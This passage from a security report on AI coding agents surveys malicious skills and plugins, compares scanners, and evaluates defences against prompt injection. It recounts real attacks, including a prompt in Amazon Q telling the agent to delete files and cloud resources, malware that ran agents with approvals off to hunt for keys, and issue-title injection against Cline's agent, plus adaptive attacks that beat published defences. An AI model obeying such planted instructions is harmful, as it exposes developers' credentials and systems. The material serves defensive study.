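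Liu, Chen and colleagues labelled 632 harmful elements in their 157 skills and found 84.2% of them in the file of written instructions, compared with 8.5% in scripts. Instruction files can also contain commands to run, and only about a third of all the elements tried to influence the agent. The most common element was a step that downloads and runs a script from elsewhere.

The same study found two mostly separate groups of attackers. "Data thieves" ran outside scripts without trying to override the agent's instructions, and accounted for 110 skills. "Agent hijackers" tried to override the instructions without running outside scripts, and accounted for 16. Another eight skills did both. The first group would be much smaller without the actor who copied one template, since 83 of that actor's 85 skills collected credentials and ran outside scripts.

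Attackers do use planted instructions against skill users, but in most recorded cases they use them to deliver conventional malware. Few seem to have needed the subtler techniques from the laboratory. This may partly reflect what researchers can detect, since a download from an unknown address is much easier to spot than a contextual injection.

### When scanners disagree

Some of the highest percentages of skills flagged as suspicious come from the marketplaces' own scanners. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Or Not*, collected 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and GitHub and compared the results of several scanners. In its combined results, ClawHub marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, compared with 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory.

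| Scanner | Flagged on ClawHub | Flagged on skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's scanner | 41.9% | Not used |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | Not used |
| The researchers' own, using GPT-5.3 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Cisco | 16.7% | 14.0% |
| Agent Trust Hub | Not used | 13.8% |
| Snyk | Not used | 7.7% |
| Socket | Not used | 3.8% |

The scanners also flag different skills. Five of them examined the same 27,111 skills on skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 by only one, and 33 by all five. Some disagreement is healthy because the scanners look for different things, but companies that relied on different scanners would block largely different sets of skills.

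Counting repositories instead of skills can raise the figures further. Scanners flagged 19.3% of the skills on skills.sh, but 45.9% of the repositories contained at least one flagged skill, because many repositories hold several skills.

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that most of the alarms were false. They took 2,887 skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own had rated as serious risks, and had a language model compare each skill with its surrounding repository. The model considered the repository malicious for only 0.52% of the skills. This supports their suspicion and is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on false alarms when attacks are rare.

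The 0.52% is a share of the skills that two scanners had already flagged, not of all 238,180. The team left out ClawHub, where the best-documented campaign took place, because skills there have no GitHub repository to compare. The model read at most three code files from each repository, and only 100 lines of each, so it could easily have missed a backdoor like the one Koi found deep inside working code. A repository that matches its skill isn't necessarily safe, since an attacker can write both.

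### How many people the skills reached

Surveys count skills, but a malicious skill does no harm until someone uses it. Antiy CERT found 60 malicious packages from one uploader still available on ClawHub, with 14,285 downloads in total. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake version of ClawHub's command-line tool. ClawHub removed the fake on 3 February, but a copy under a slightly different name was still live and had nearly 100 installations.

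These figures don't measure how many people were compromised. Snyk warns that attackers can inflate download counts, and someone who downloads a skill may never run its fake prerequisite. Snyk also says it doesn't assume that every malicious skill led to a successful compromise. But some victims may go uncounted, because an attacker with a stolen key can log in as the developer, who may not discover the theft until much later, if ever.

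AIR, the company behind the Plugin4Shell disclosure, has published much larger numbers. It says that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through takeovers of their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. In the summary in its Plugin4Shell post, AIR doesn't say who carried out the takeovers or how it estimated the number of agents. The takeovers may have been a large demonstration by AIR itself, but if criminals carried them out, they would be among the biggest known attacks on agent users. If the 134,000 comes from download counts, it would also include repeat installs and people who deleted a skill long before the takeover.

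An independent check found the same weakness on a smaller scale. Holzbauer and colleagues looked for skills listed under abandoned account names, as in the test on Anthropic's community marketplace, and found 121 in seven repositories. The median skill had 25 downloads and the most downloaded had 2,032. The team reserved the account names so attackers couldn't claim them, and didn't replace any code. It checked only repositories with at least five stars, which may explain part of the difference from AIR's figure.

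AIR also ran its own test, described in The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. AIR published a skill that claimed to build landing pages with a Google design tool, submitted it to a repository with about 36,000 stars, and advertised it on Instagram to users without technical training. Every scanner AIR tried rated the skill as safe. AIR says the skill reached more than 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts.

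The skill collected only the user's email address, so AIR's statement that it "seized control" of these agents describes what an attacker could have done, not what AIR did. AIR may have counted agents by the addresses it received, which would be a better measure than downloads and would explain how it recognised corporate accounts, but its summary doesn't confirm this. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the figures come from AIR alone and that the company was launching its own skill marketplace. The test shows that an advertisement and a popular repository can bring an unknown skill to many people, but it is weaker evidence about professional developers, who weren't its audience.

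### Attacks on the tools themselves

Attackers have also compromised software that developers already trusted. In July 2025 someone got a malicious prompt into Amazon Q Developer's extension for VS Code, and Amazon shipped it to users in an official release. The prompt instructed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon withdrew the release and said an error in the attacker's code had stopped the prompt from running, so no model is known to have followed it. The attacker had exploited a conventional weakness in how Amazon handled code changes.

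In August 2025, attackers stole a publishing token for Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects, and released altered versions. An ordinary installation script collected credentials and posted them in public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts. It also looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon's command-line agent, and ran any it found with approval prompts turned off, instructing them to search the machine for wallets and keys. The malware was already running with the developer's permissions and instructed the agent directly, so this was not indirect prompt injection.

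The attack on Cline in February 2026 seems to have involved both planted instructions and ordinary malware. Cline's maintainers used an agent running Claude to sort new GitHub issues. The researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in an issue's title could get this agent to run commands, which an attacker could use to reach the project's publishing credentials. Days after he published his findings, someone used a stolen token to release an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. Its installation script put OpenClaw on users' machines without asking them.

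The attacker probably obtained the token by Khan's route, in which case the maintainers' model followed planted instructions. The developers who installed the update, however, were affected by a normal script that would have worked even if they had never started the agent. The damage was limited because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but the same script could have installed any program.

A later case is closer to the attacks in the experiments. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* covers skills that Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, discovered. The agents themselves appear to have collected the credentials by following the skills' instructions. Vercel and GitHub took down the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Anyone who had already installed a skill still had to delete it by hand, and copies of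 the instructions may remain in other projects.

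## Defences that screen what the agent reads

The simplest protection against a malicious plugin is to keep developers from installing it. Marketplaces can review the plugins they list, publishers can sign them, and scanners can check them for harmful content. But issues, web pages and error reports don't come through a marketplace, so someone has to filter that text before it reaches the model or train the model to resist it.

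### Marketplace review

Guo and colleagues describe the moderation on public skill platforms as light, which leaves much of the checking to outside tools and users. A follow-up by Zhao and colleagues shows how slowly one marketplace improved. Their snapshot of ClawHub from 20 April 2026, more than two months after Koi and Snyk published their surveys, contained 627 malicious skills. When they checked again on 15 July, they found only 23 of the 627, all labelled malicious or suspicious. The clean-up was thorough but late, and removing a listing doesn't delete copies people have already installed.

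Two accounts published 552 of the 627 skills (88%). A marketplace that tied each account to a verified person or company could have stopped most of these uploads by blocking two publishers, who would have found it harder to return under new names. Identity checks do much less against someone who steals an honest publisher's credentials, as the attackers did with Nx. They also don't help when an honest publisher's product passes on text from strangers, as Sentry's and Context7's servers did.

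### Signed tool definitions

MCP doesn't require a publisher to prove who wrote a tool's metadata. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension that would:

1. The publisher signs the tool's full definition, including its description, parameters, version number and the permissions it needs.
2. The harness checks the signature against the publisher's public key before showing the tool to the user or the model. It can hide a tool that fails the check or display a warning.
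3. When the user approves the tool, the harness stores the version number and a hash of the definition.
4. If the definition later changes, the harness asks for approval again, even if the publisher kept the old version number.

Signing tool descriptions would stop an outsider from publishing a tool under a trusted company's name, provided the harness knows the company's real key. It would also expose a "rug pull", in which a server changes a tool's description after approval. Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that the design is feasible, but they argued for its security without testing it against attackers.

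The proposal uses "tool poisoning" to mean a tool that imitates a trusted one. Invariant's poisoned adding tool was different, because its own publisher wrote the instructions to steal a key into the description. That publisher could validly sign the description. A valid signature on a harmful skill or tool proves only that whoever holds the signing key signed that exact text. The signature is still useful after an attack, because it shows whose signing key to revoke and which other tools to distrust.

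A signed definition also doesn't prevent the server's behaviour from changing. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose operator changes the program on the server so that it searches the user's documents, while leaving the description and version number the same. They suggest adding a hash of the server's interface specification to the definition, which would reveal a change in the kinds of request the server accepts. But a server's behaviour can change without a change to its interface, so the protection in this example would have to come from limits on which files the tool can read.

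Repeated approval also has a drawback, because every legitimate update produces another prompt and users already approve almost every prompt they see. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that re-approval needs careful design. A prompt that highlighted the changed sentences would help more than one that only announced a new version.

### Pinning with a check

A pin ties what the developer installs to the commit the marketplace reviewed, but only if the agent checks which commit it received. Plugin4Shell was possible because four agents lacked that check.

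With the check in place, everyone who installs the plugin gets the text that the reviewer saw, including any harmful instruction the reviewer missed. The pin doesn't cover what a remote server sends during a session, and it covers dependencies only if the publisher has frozen them as well. It also delays security fixes, because a corrected version can't reach users until someone has reviewed it and moved the pin.

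### Testing scanners on skills that have been run

Since signatures and pins can't distinguish good instructions from bad ones, a reviewer has to read the skill or use a scanner. Researchers have had trouble comparing scanners, partly because public collections of malicious skills are small and repetitive. Guo and colleagues built MalSkillBench, published in June 2026, to fix this. It contains 4,000 harmless skills and 3,944 malicious ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 were found in the wild and 27 came from the test files of existing scanners. The team generated the other 3,214.

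To generate the malicious skills, a language model with its refusals removed combined a genuine skill with an attack pattern from a malicious software package or a collection of prompt injections. The team then installed each candidate in OpenCode, inside an isolated container, and gave the agent a task that matched the skill's advertised purpose. Monitoring software recorded files, processes and network connections. A candidate entered the benchmark if the record showed a sign of the intended attack, such as a connection to a particular address, or if a second language model judged with enough confidence that the attack had occurred. If a candidate failed, the system could revise it up to three times.

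This procedure confirmed 94.5% of the candidates that used malicious code and 75.8% of those that used planted instructions. The second figure includes cases in which the agent noticed the instruction and refused it, because the skill still contained an attack, so it is not an attack success rate. The label "runtime-verified" is therefore stronger for the code attacks, which leave traces on the machine, than for the instruction attacks, where verification mostly depends on a model's judgment. However, two researchers checked 300 of the generated skills by hand and agreed with the label every time.

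The table shows how many malicious skills four scanner configurations caught, overall and by type of attack, and how many of the 4,000 harmless skills they flagged.

| Scanner | All malicious skills | Planted instructions | Malicious code | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, rules and a language model | 98.4% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 937 |
| Cisco, rules and a language model | 92.7% | 83.1% | 96.5% | 1,465 |
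| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 86.6% | 74.8% | 99.2% | 620 |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 18.7% | 46.9% | 384 |

Three of the four scanners did clearly worse on planted instructions than on code attacks. The gap was widest for attacks that slant the agent's answers, of which AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% and the model-based version of Cisco's scanner caught 32.1%. The fourth, Sentry, caught 98.4% of all attacks and almost as many planted instructions as code attacks, but it also flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless skills. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 98.4% as the strongest scanner's rate on code alone and says that this scanner "collapses" on planted instructions, which the paper's detailed results contradict.

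In the hypothetical marketplace of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, a scanner with Sentry's error rates would catch 98 of the 100 and flag about 2,300 harmless skills. Only about one alarm in 25 would be correct. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus products, flagged only 4 harmless skills in the benchmark but caught just 21.6% of the malicious ones. In the same marketplace, it would raise about 10 false alarms and miss 78 of the malicious skills.

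Both false-alarm figures depend on the choice of harmless skills. Guo and colleagues used the most downloaded ClawHub skills that had passed the platform's screening. Popular skills are a hard test because they often install helper programs and ask for keys. But ClawHub's screening includes VirusTotal, so it may already have removed skills that VirusTotal would have flagged, and VirusTotal's false-alarm figure of 4 may be too low.

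The choice of malicious skills affects the results even more. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 skills found in the wild, four times its rate on the full benchmark. Most of those skills came from campaigns that delivered recognisable malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of that group. It caught only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials by other means. A marketplace that chose a scanner by its record against last winter's attacks could easily choose one that misses new kinds of attack.

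Detectors built for prompt injection in other settings did not transfer to skills. Attention Tracker flagged every skill in the benchmark, harmless or not. Llama Guard 3 raised only 6 false alarms but caught just 12.9% of the malicious skills. This is unsurprising because a skill consists entirely of instructions, so a detector that looks for instructions cannot tell malicious skills from harmless ones. Guo and colleagues also paired these detectors with scanners for malicious software packages. When a flag from either tool was enough, the pairs that caught most attacks raised too many false alarms, and when both tools had to flag a skill, the pairs with few false alarms missed most attacks.

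### Analysing prose and code as one program

Zhao and colleagues published the scanner SCS in October 2026. Their example is a malicious presentation skill that contains instructions for the agent to run a backup script, which uploads a file. The instructions and the script could each appear in a legitimate skill, so SCS tries to trace the file from one to the other.

A language model first translates each written step into a simple program, using a short list of operations such as reading a file, running a script or sending data. Ordinary software checks the translation for errors. SCS then joins this program to the skill's scripts in a single graph that shows where data goes. SCS labels each piece of data by how trustworthy its source is, how confidential it is and which operations produced it. When two pieces are combined, the result takes the lower trust label and the higher confidentiality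 label. SCS then applies fixed rules to search for dangerous paths, such as confidential data reaching a network request.

This reduces the role of the model's judgment, because the model mostly translates and decisions follow from the rules. SCS still uses a model to judge whether text that seems to override the agent's safety rules is a real attempt or, say, a quoted example. In a test on 400 steps from real skills, between 92.5% and 94.5% of the translations were fully correct, depending on the model.

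Zhao and colleagues compared SCS with seven other defences on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills. Averaged over five models, SCS caught 95.2% of the malicious skills and had the highest accuracy, at 85.6%. AI-Infra-Guard came second with 83.1%. These averages don't show where SCS's lead comes from.

| Model used by the scanner | Accuracy of SCS | Accuracy of AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.3% | 85.0% |
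| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.9% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0% | 85.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.6% | 69.7% |

The two scanners perform about equally with four of the five models, but SCS does much better with the fifth, so it depends less on the choice of model. It also costs less to run because it uses about a quarter as many tokens on average. The comparison leaves out Sentry's scanner, the strongest in MalSkillBench.

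SCS flagged 2,473 skills on ClawHub, and the team confirmed 627 of them as malicious, so about one alarm in four was correct. A research team can manage that many alarms, but the figures don't measure how many malicious skills SCS missed.

SCS can't detect values that exist only when the skill runs, such as the command that Hall and Engelbrecht hid in an address record. It also recognises only the operations on its lists, which cover Python, JavaScript and shell scripts. Zhao and colleagues have published those lists, which helps other researchers but also lets an attacker look for an operation that isn't on them. The graph can show that a file leaves the machine, but not whether the user's company agreed to it.

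### Training the model to rank or ignore instructions

Material that the agent fetches often reaches the model without review, so developers train the model to resist injected instructions. The main method is instruction-hierarchy training, which Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024. They created examples in which lower-ranked text either fits or conflicts with higher-ranked instructions, and trained the model to follow text that fits and answer as if conflicting text weren't there. For web pages and tool results, they used a simpler rule, that the model should ignore any instructions in them.

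Preference training targets injection more specifically. Each training example contains a user's request, data with a planted instruction, and two possible answers. One answer does what the user asked, and the other follows the planted instruction. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Meta SecAlign was trained this way. A related method, StruQ, puts the user's instructions and the outside data in separate parts of the input and trains the model to follow instructions only from the first part.

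Spotlighting marks untrusted text and doesn't need any training. The software adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text, and the prompt explains what the markers mean. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside hardened system prompts and a separate detection service. Another simple technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it.

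These methods all depend on correct labels, so they offer little protection against text that the harness has relabelled as a user message, or against a skill, which the agent is supposed to follow.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers of these methods usually reported very low attack success rates, but they mostly measured them with a fixed list of known attacks. A real attacker can study the defence and revise the attack after seeing each result. An adaptive evaluation imitates this by having a tester repeatedly propose attacks, score the results and modify the most promising ones.

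Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did this to 12 published defences in October 2025. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They chose from four kinds of attack according to the defence: mathematical optimisation of the text, a model trained by trial and error to write attacks, a search in which a model keeps altering the best attempts, and a competition with over 500 human participants. Ten of the 12 defences address prompt injection. (The other two address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.)

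| Defence | How it works | Result of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by how far to trust it | Over 95% success |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% success |
| StruQ | Training with separate slots | Success in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Preference training | 96% success |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate models that detect injections | Over 90% success against each |
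| PIGuard | Separate model that detects injections | 71% success |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the job again without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76% success, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, and Meta SecAlign's developers had reported 2%. Many of the attacks that beat these defences presented the harmful action as a step the user's task required, so repeating the user's request, as prompt sandwiching does, did not rule it out. The detectors missed attacks because the texts didn't look hostile, and a stricter detector would have flagged more harmless texts.

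These rates were measured with a powerful attacker. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, and they could see each detector's confidence score when attacking it. Someone attacking a commercial coding agent wouldn't normally have that score, though anyone can download an open detector and practise on it. The human results suggest that the extra information isn't essential. On a selected group of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, who had only limited feedback, together found a successful attack every time. There were hundreds of participants, so a single attacker would do worse.

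The agent tests used simulated office tools, not coding agents, and the models are now old, so the percentages don't measure the current risk to a developer. The finding about method has held up better. A low score against a fixed list of attacks gives very little evidence about an attacker who can try again. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth using because they are easy to add and stop careless attacks, but stacking several didn't stop adaptive attacks.

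*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar outcome on newer models. An automated attacker tried to extract secrets from systems with nine different defence set-ups, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. In separate tests with default safety settings on, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each revealed all the secrets, although Claude took longest to do so.

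### What the vendors' own figures cover

Vendors have since trained newer models, and some vendors' system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release, include figures for how well the model resists prompt injection. These figures vary widely with the setting and the number of attack attempts. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and VentureBeat reports results from its system card.

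| Setting for Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Operating a graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Operating a graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Operating a graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |

The coding score of 0% is good evidence about the kind of attack in the vendor's test, but weak evidence about a poisoned skill. In independent experiments on Claude Code, a similar product, the revised skills of Jia and colleagues (on the same Opus 4.6) and the delegation attack of He and colleagues (on the later Opus 4.8) each succeeded about 30% of the time. These attacks probably work because they avoid the situation the model has learned to distrust. Jia and colleagues put the text in a skill the agent is supposed to follow, while He and colleagues get the harness to turn it into a user message.

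The most useful numbers for comparing vendors come from a benchmark of indirect prompt injections by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes them from the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Attack succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
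| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, Opus 5 had a failure rate of 0.2%, down from 0.5% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely to fail as Opus 5, and barely better than GPT-5.5. Anthropic published this comparison and its own models did best, but the benchmark belongs to an outside firm, and differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

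The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that browser agents running on Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of all such attacks, the true success rate could still be a little over 2%. They aren't a random sample, since attackers will write new attacks.

Even a 0.2% success rate matters when many agents read the same text. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a popular project's issues and 1,000 agents open it. If each has a 0.2% chance of obeying, the attacker can expect about two successes.

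The available comparison for Google's models uses attacks that people devised in a Gray Swan competition. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of these attacks succeeded against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude when testers replayed them. Replayed attacks are again a fixed list, even if skilled people wrote them. The Google DeepMind team therefore asked whether prompt injection was now solved or whether testers needed a better attacker.

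### A stronger attacker

The researchers built one from AI agents working in teams. Each agent writes a planted text, tries it on the target model and receives a score that gives partial credit for a near miss. Agents post notes for their teammates and can look up the best attempts by any team. Each team starts with a suggested strategy, and the system can draw on texts that worked in earlier searches.

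Kurakin and colleagues tested the targets on 100 simulated jobs, with the planted text in the last tool result. The attacker's goal was a random, harmless action in an unrelated area. In one job, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the attacker wants the model to record some health measurements. A model may refuse to steal a password only because it recognises theft, so they chose harmless goals to test whether it would follow instructions in a tool result at all.

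The strongest version of the attacker could still reliably get models to obey the planted text, including models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash had very low resistance despite their high general ability. Every target became easier to attack when the team used more capable models as attackers. Progress in AI will therefore help attackers as well as defenders, and a model's measured resistance may fall over time even if the model doesn't change.

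The study doesn't show that the same models would carry out harmful actions at the same rate, since it deliberately removed harm as a reason to refuse. The team also switched off the protections that Google runs outside the Gemini models, so users of the finished products may be safer than the results suggest. Still, individually harmless actions can add up to an attack. Ransomware, for example, can work by listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, which are all normal administrative jobs.

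Kurakin and colleagues point out that most teams keep their adaptive attackers private because criminals could use them. They found only one that anyone could download and run, and it had little success even against an older generation of models. A company choosing a coding agent can therefore repeat a fixed benchmark, but it has to rely mostly on the vendor's claims about how the model does against adaptive attackers.

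### How developers have responded

The developers no longer claim that training will solve prompt injection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved. PYMNTS reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded 1% of the time in Anthropic's tests, and describes that rate as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem.

One technical response is to train the model against an attacker that adapts. Nasr and colleagues note that in earlier work on image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks had failed, while training on freshly optimised attacks had produced some real resistance. Kurakin and colleagues describe GPT-Red, in which an attacking model and a defending model train against each other. *CoDeL* (2026) similarly proposes a defence that evolves with its attacker. The resistance in the image work covered only the kinds of attack used in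 training, so a model trained this way could still fail against an attack through a skill or a relabelled message that the training didn't include.

Only one of the nine set-ups in the 2026 test on extracting secrets leaked nothing, over 15,000 attacks. It used ordinary program code, rather than the model's judgment, to check each reply before the user received it. This was easy because the developers knew which secrets to look for and data could leave the system only in a reply. A coding agent can also send data out through a command or damage a project by editing a file, and a filter on its replies would miss both.

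## Defences that limit what the agent can do

Other defences limit the harm the model can do when it follows a planted instruction. Most of them apply least privilege, an old security principle that a program should get only the access its current job requires. An agent fixing a test has to edit the project and run the tests, but it rarely needs the developer's SSH keys or unrestricted internet access.

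In Codex, a developer can set such limits in a profile, which OpenAI's *Permissions* describes as a combination of file rules and network rules. A read-only profile, for example, lets the agent inspect an unfamiliar project without changing it. The harness and the operating system enforce these limits, so text in the context cannot override them. Claude Code's permission rules work the same way. Anthropic explains that instructions in a prompt or a CLAUDE.md file affect what the model tries to do, but not what the harness allows.

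### File and network limits

To be effective, a sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. Anthropic points out that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any SSH key it can read, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

Sandboxes also restrict code that command review tends to miss. For example, a reviewer has no reason to reject the command that runs the failing test, even though it executes strangers' code. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits while that code runs, even if the code does more than the command's name suggests.

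The table compares the defaults in Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 with those in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* from June 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the developer's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off until the developer turns it on | On |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | The working directory and a temporary directory | The workspace, including temporary directories |
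| Network access for sandboxed commands | Approved domains only, starting from an empty list | None |
| Project files that sandboxed commands can't change | Settings, skills, hooks, editor settings and parts of the git folder | The `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders |
| Who decides on requests for more access | A reviewing model, in most interactive sessions | The developer |

By default, Claude Code sets no operating-system limit on its shell commands and relies mainly on the reviewing model. Codex starts with an operating-system limit and allows exceptions. This can interrupt ordinary work. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, so even a routine commit has to run outside the sandbox, whereas Claude Code protects only the parts of that folder that can run code or change git's behaviour.

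Claude Code's sandbox leaves several gaps even when it is turned on. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost every file on the computer, including those that contain credentials. The agent's own file tools, local MCP servers and hooks run outside the sandbox, and native Windows has no sandbox at all. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless it is configured to stop. The model can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and the user sees no prompt if a saved allow rule matches the command. Administrators can close these last two gaps for a whole company. Anthropic recommends running the entire program in a container or virtual machine to put everything inside one boundary.

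Hall and Engelbrecht built a repository whose setup script fetched a hidden command from an address record on the internet. In either product's sandbox, that lookup would probably have failed, because the script would have had no direct access to the network. The agent might then have asked for more access, but the developer or the reviewing model would have had a chance to question the unusual request.

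Network rules are also fairly coarse. Claude Code's sandbox checks the name of the host a command contacts, but by default it doesn't decrypt the traffic. If a developer allows GitHub, the sandbox can't distinguish a push to the team's private repository from a push to an attacker's public one. Codex limits exposure to incoming web content by giving its search tool stored copies of pages by default. OpenAI says this reduces the risk from live pages but that users should still treat the results as untrusted.

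Older controls that inspect the text of a command are weaker than sandboxes. Liu and colleagues report that in Cursor before version 2.3, commands built into the shell ran without approval even when the list of permitted commands was empty. They also describe a flaw in Claude Code that let a project's configuration file run code before the developer saw the dialog asking whether to trust the project. Sandboxes can have bugs too, but they don't depend on predicting from its text what a command will do.

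### Credentials that expire or stay hidden

A short-lived credential expires after minutes or hours, and a narrow one works for only one repository or service. Both reduce what a thief can do with a stolen credential. In Invariant's GitHub demonstration, a token limited to the public repository would have prevented the agent from reading the private ones. A short lifetime alone wouldn't have helped, because the agent misused its access during the same session.

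Codex's cloud version keeps some secrets away from the agent. A setup phase can use the network and the stored secrets to install what the project needs. The harness then removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and by default the agent works offline. This suits a job that needs a password only to download private libraries, but not one in which the agent has to test its changes against a live service.

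For those jobs, Claude Code can mask a credential. The agent's commands receive a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real value when a request goes to a permitted host. If a planted instruction makes the agent upload the credential to another server, the attacker receives only the placeholder. But the agent can still use the credential at the permitted host, so masking protects it from theft but not from misuse. Developers also have to list each credential, since Anthropic provides no built-in list. Masking applies only to commands inside the sandbox.

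### Settings, hooks and memory

Limits don't help if the agent can change them, as it could in Copilot before Microsoft fixed CVE-2025-53773. Hooks are an especially useful target for attackers. If a sandboxed command could add a hook, the next event to trigger it would run the attacker's code outside the sandbox with the developer's full access.

Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks commands from writing to its settings, hooks, skills and list of MCP servers, and allow rules cannot override this. The file tools follow separate rules. Anthropic says their writes to protected paths are never approved automatically, except in sessions where the developer has made it possible to bypass permissions.

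A cloned repository can contain a settings file, so the harness also has to restrict what that file can do. Anthropic says that a project's settings in Claude Code can't start a session in auto mode or in the mode that bypasses approval, and can't turn off the sandbox's file limits. But until version 2.1.285, a project could re-enable the unsandboxed retry after the developer had disabled it in their own settings. Every setting that loosens a safeguard needs this kind of protection, and a vendor can easily overlook one.

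These measures keep the agent away from its settings, but they don't restrict the hooks in a plugin the developer has installed, such as PromptArmor's.

Memory is harder to protect because the agent is supposed to write to it. Neither vendor's list of protected project files includes CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and developers often want the agent to update them. A change to either file at least appears in the project's version history, where a colleague might question it. Notes in the developer's home directory don't get that review. A harness could require approval for any new text that will load in later sessions, but developers would then have to answer more approval prompts.

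### Approval prompts and saved rules

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, slightly more than the 93% in its earlier account. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People may think harder about a plan than about a single command, but plans are also more often unsatisfactory for reasons unrelated to safety, so the difference doesn't measure attention directly.

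A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's reviewing model.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
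| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Early in a session, people blocked about 17%, and after 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%. Repeated prompts therefore seem to make reviewers worse, though people missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing at risk, so developers on real projects may be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were chosen to be obviously dangerous. The exact percentages may differ in ordinary work, but the artificial setting alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

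Developers also avoid permission prompts by saving allow rules. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, though it isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. Allowing an interpreter is nearly equivalent to allowing any command, because a Python program can do almost anything the developer can. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions.

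A saved permission rule applies to later commands as well as the one the developer reviewed. A developer who saves a rule allowing Python so that the agent can run one harmless script also allows every Python script the agent runs later, including any it writes after reading untrusted text. *From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that text in a repository can influence which reusable permission an agent asks for.

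OpenAI similarly lets its employees using Codex approve an action once or approve that type of action. Approving once is safer but produces more approval prompts. A useful compromise is a rule that covers one exact command, such as the project's test command, and expires with the session.

Codex always asks for approval before calling a tool from an MCP server if the tool's metadata marks it as destructive. This protects developers from accidents with correctly labelled tools, but a malicious publisher can leave the label out.

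### Letting a second model review actions

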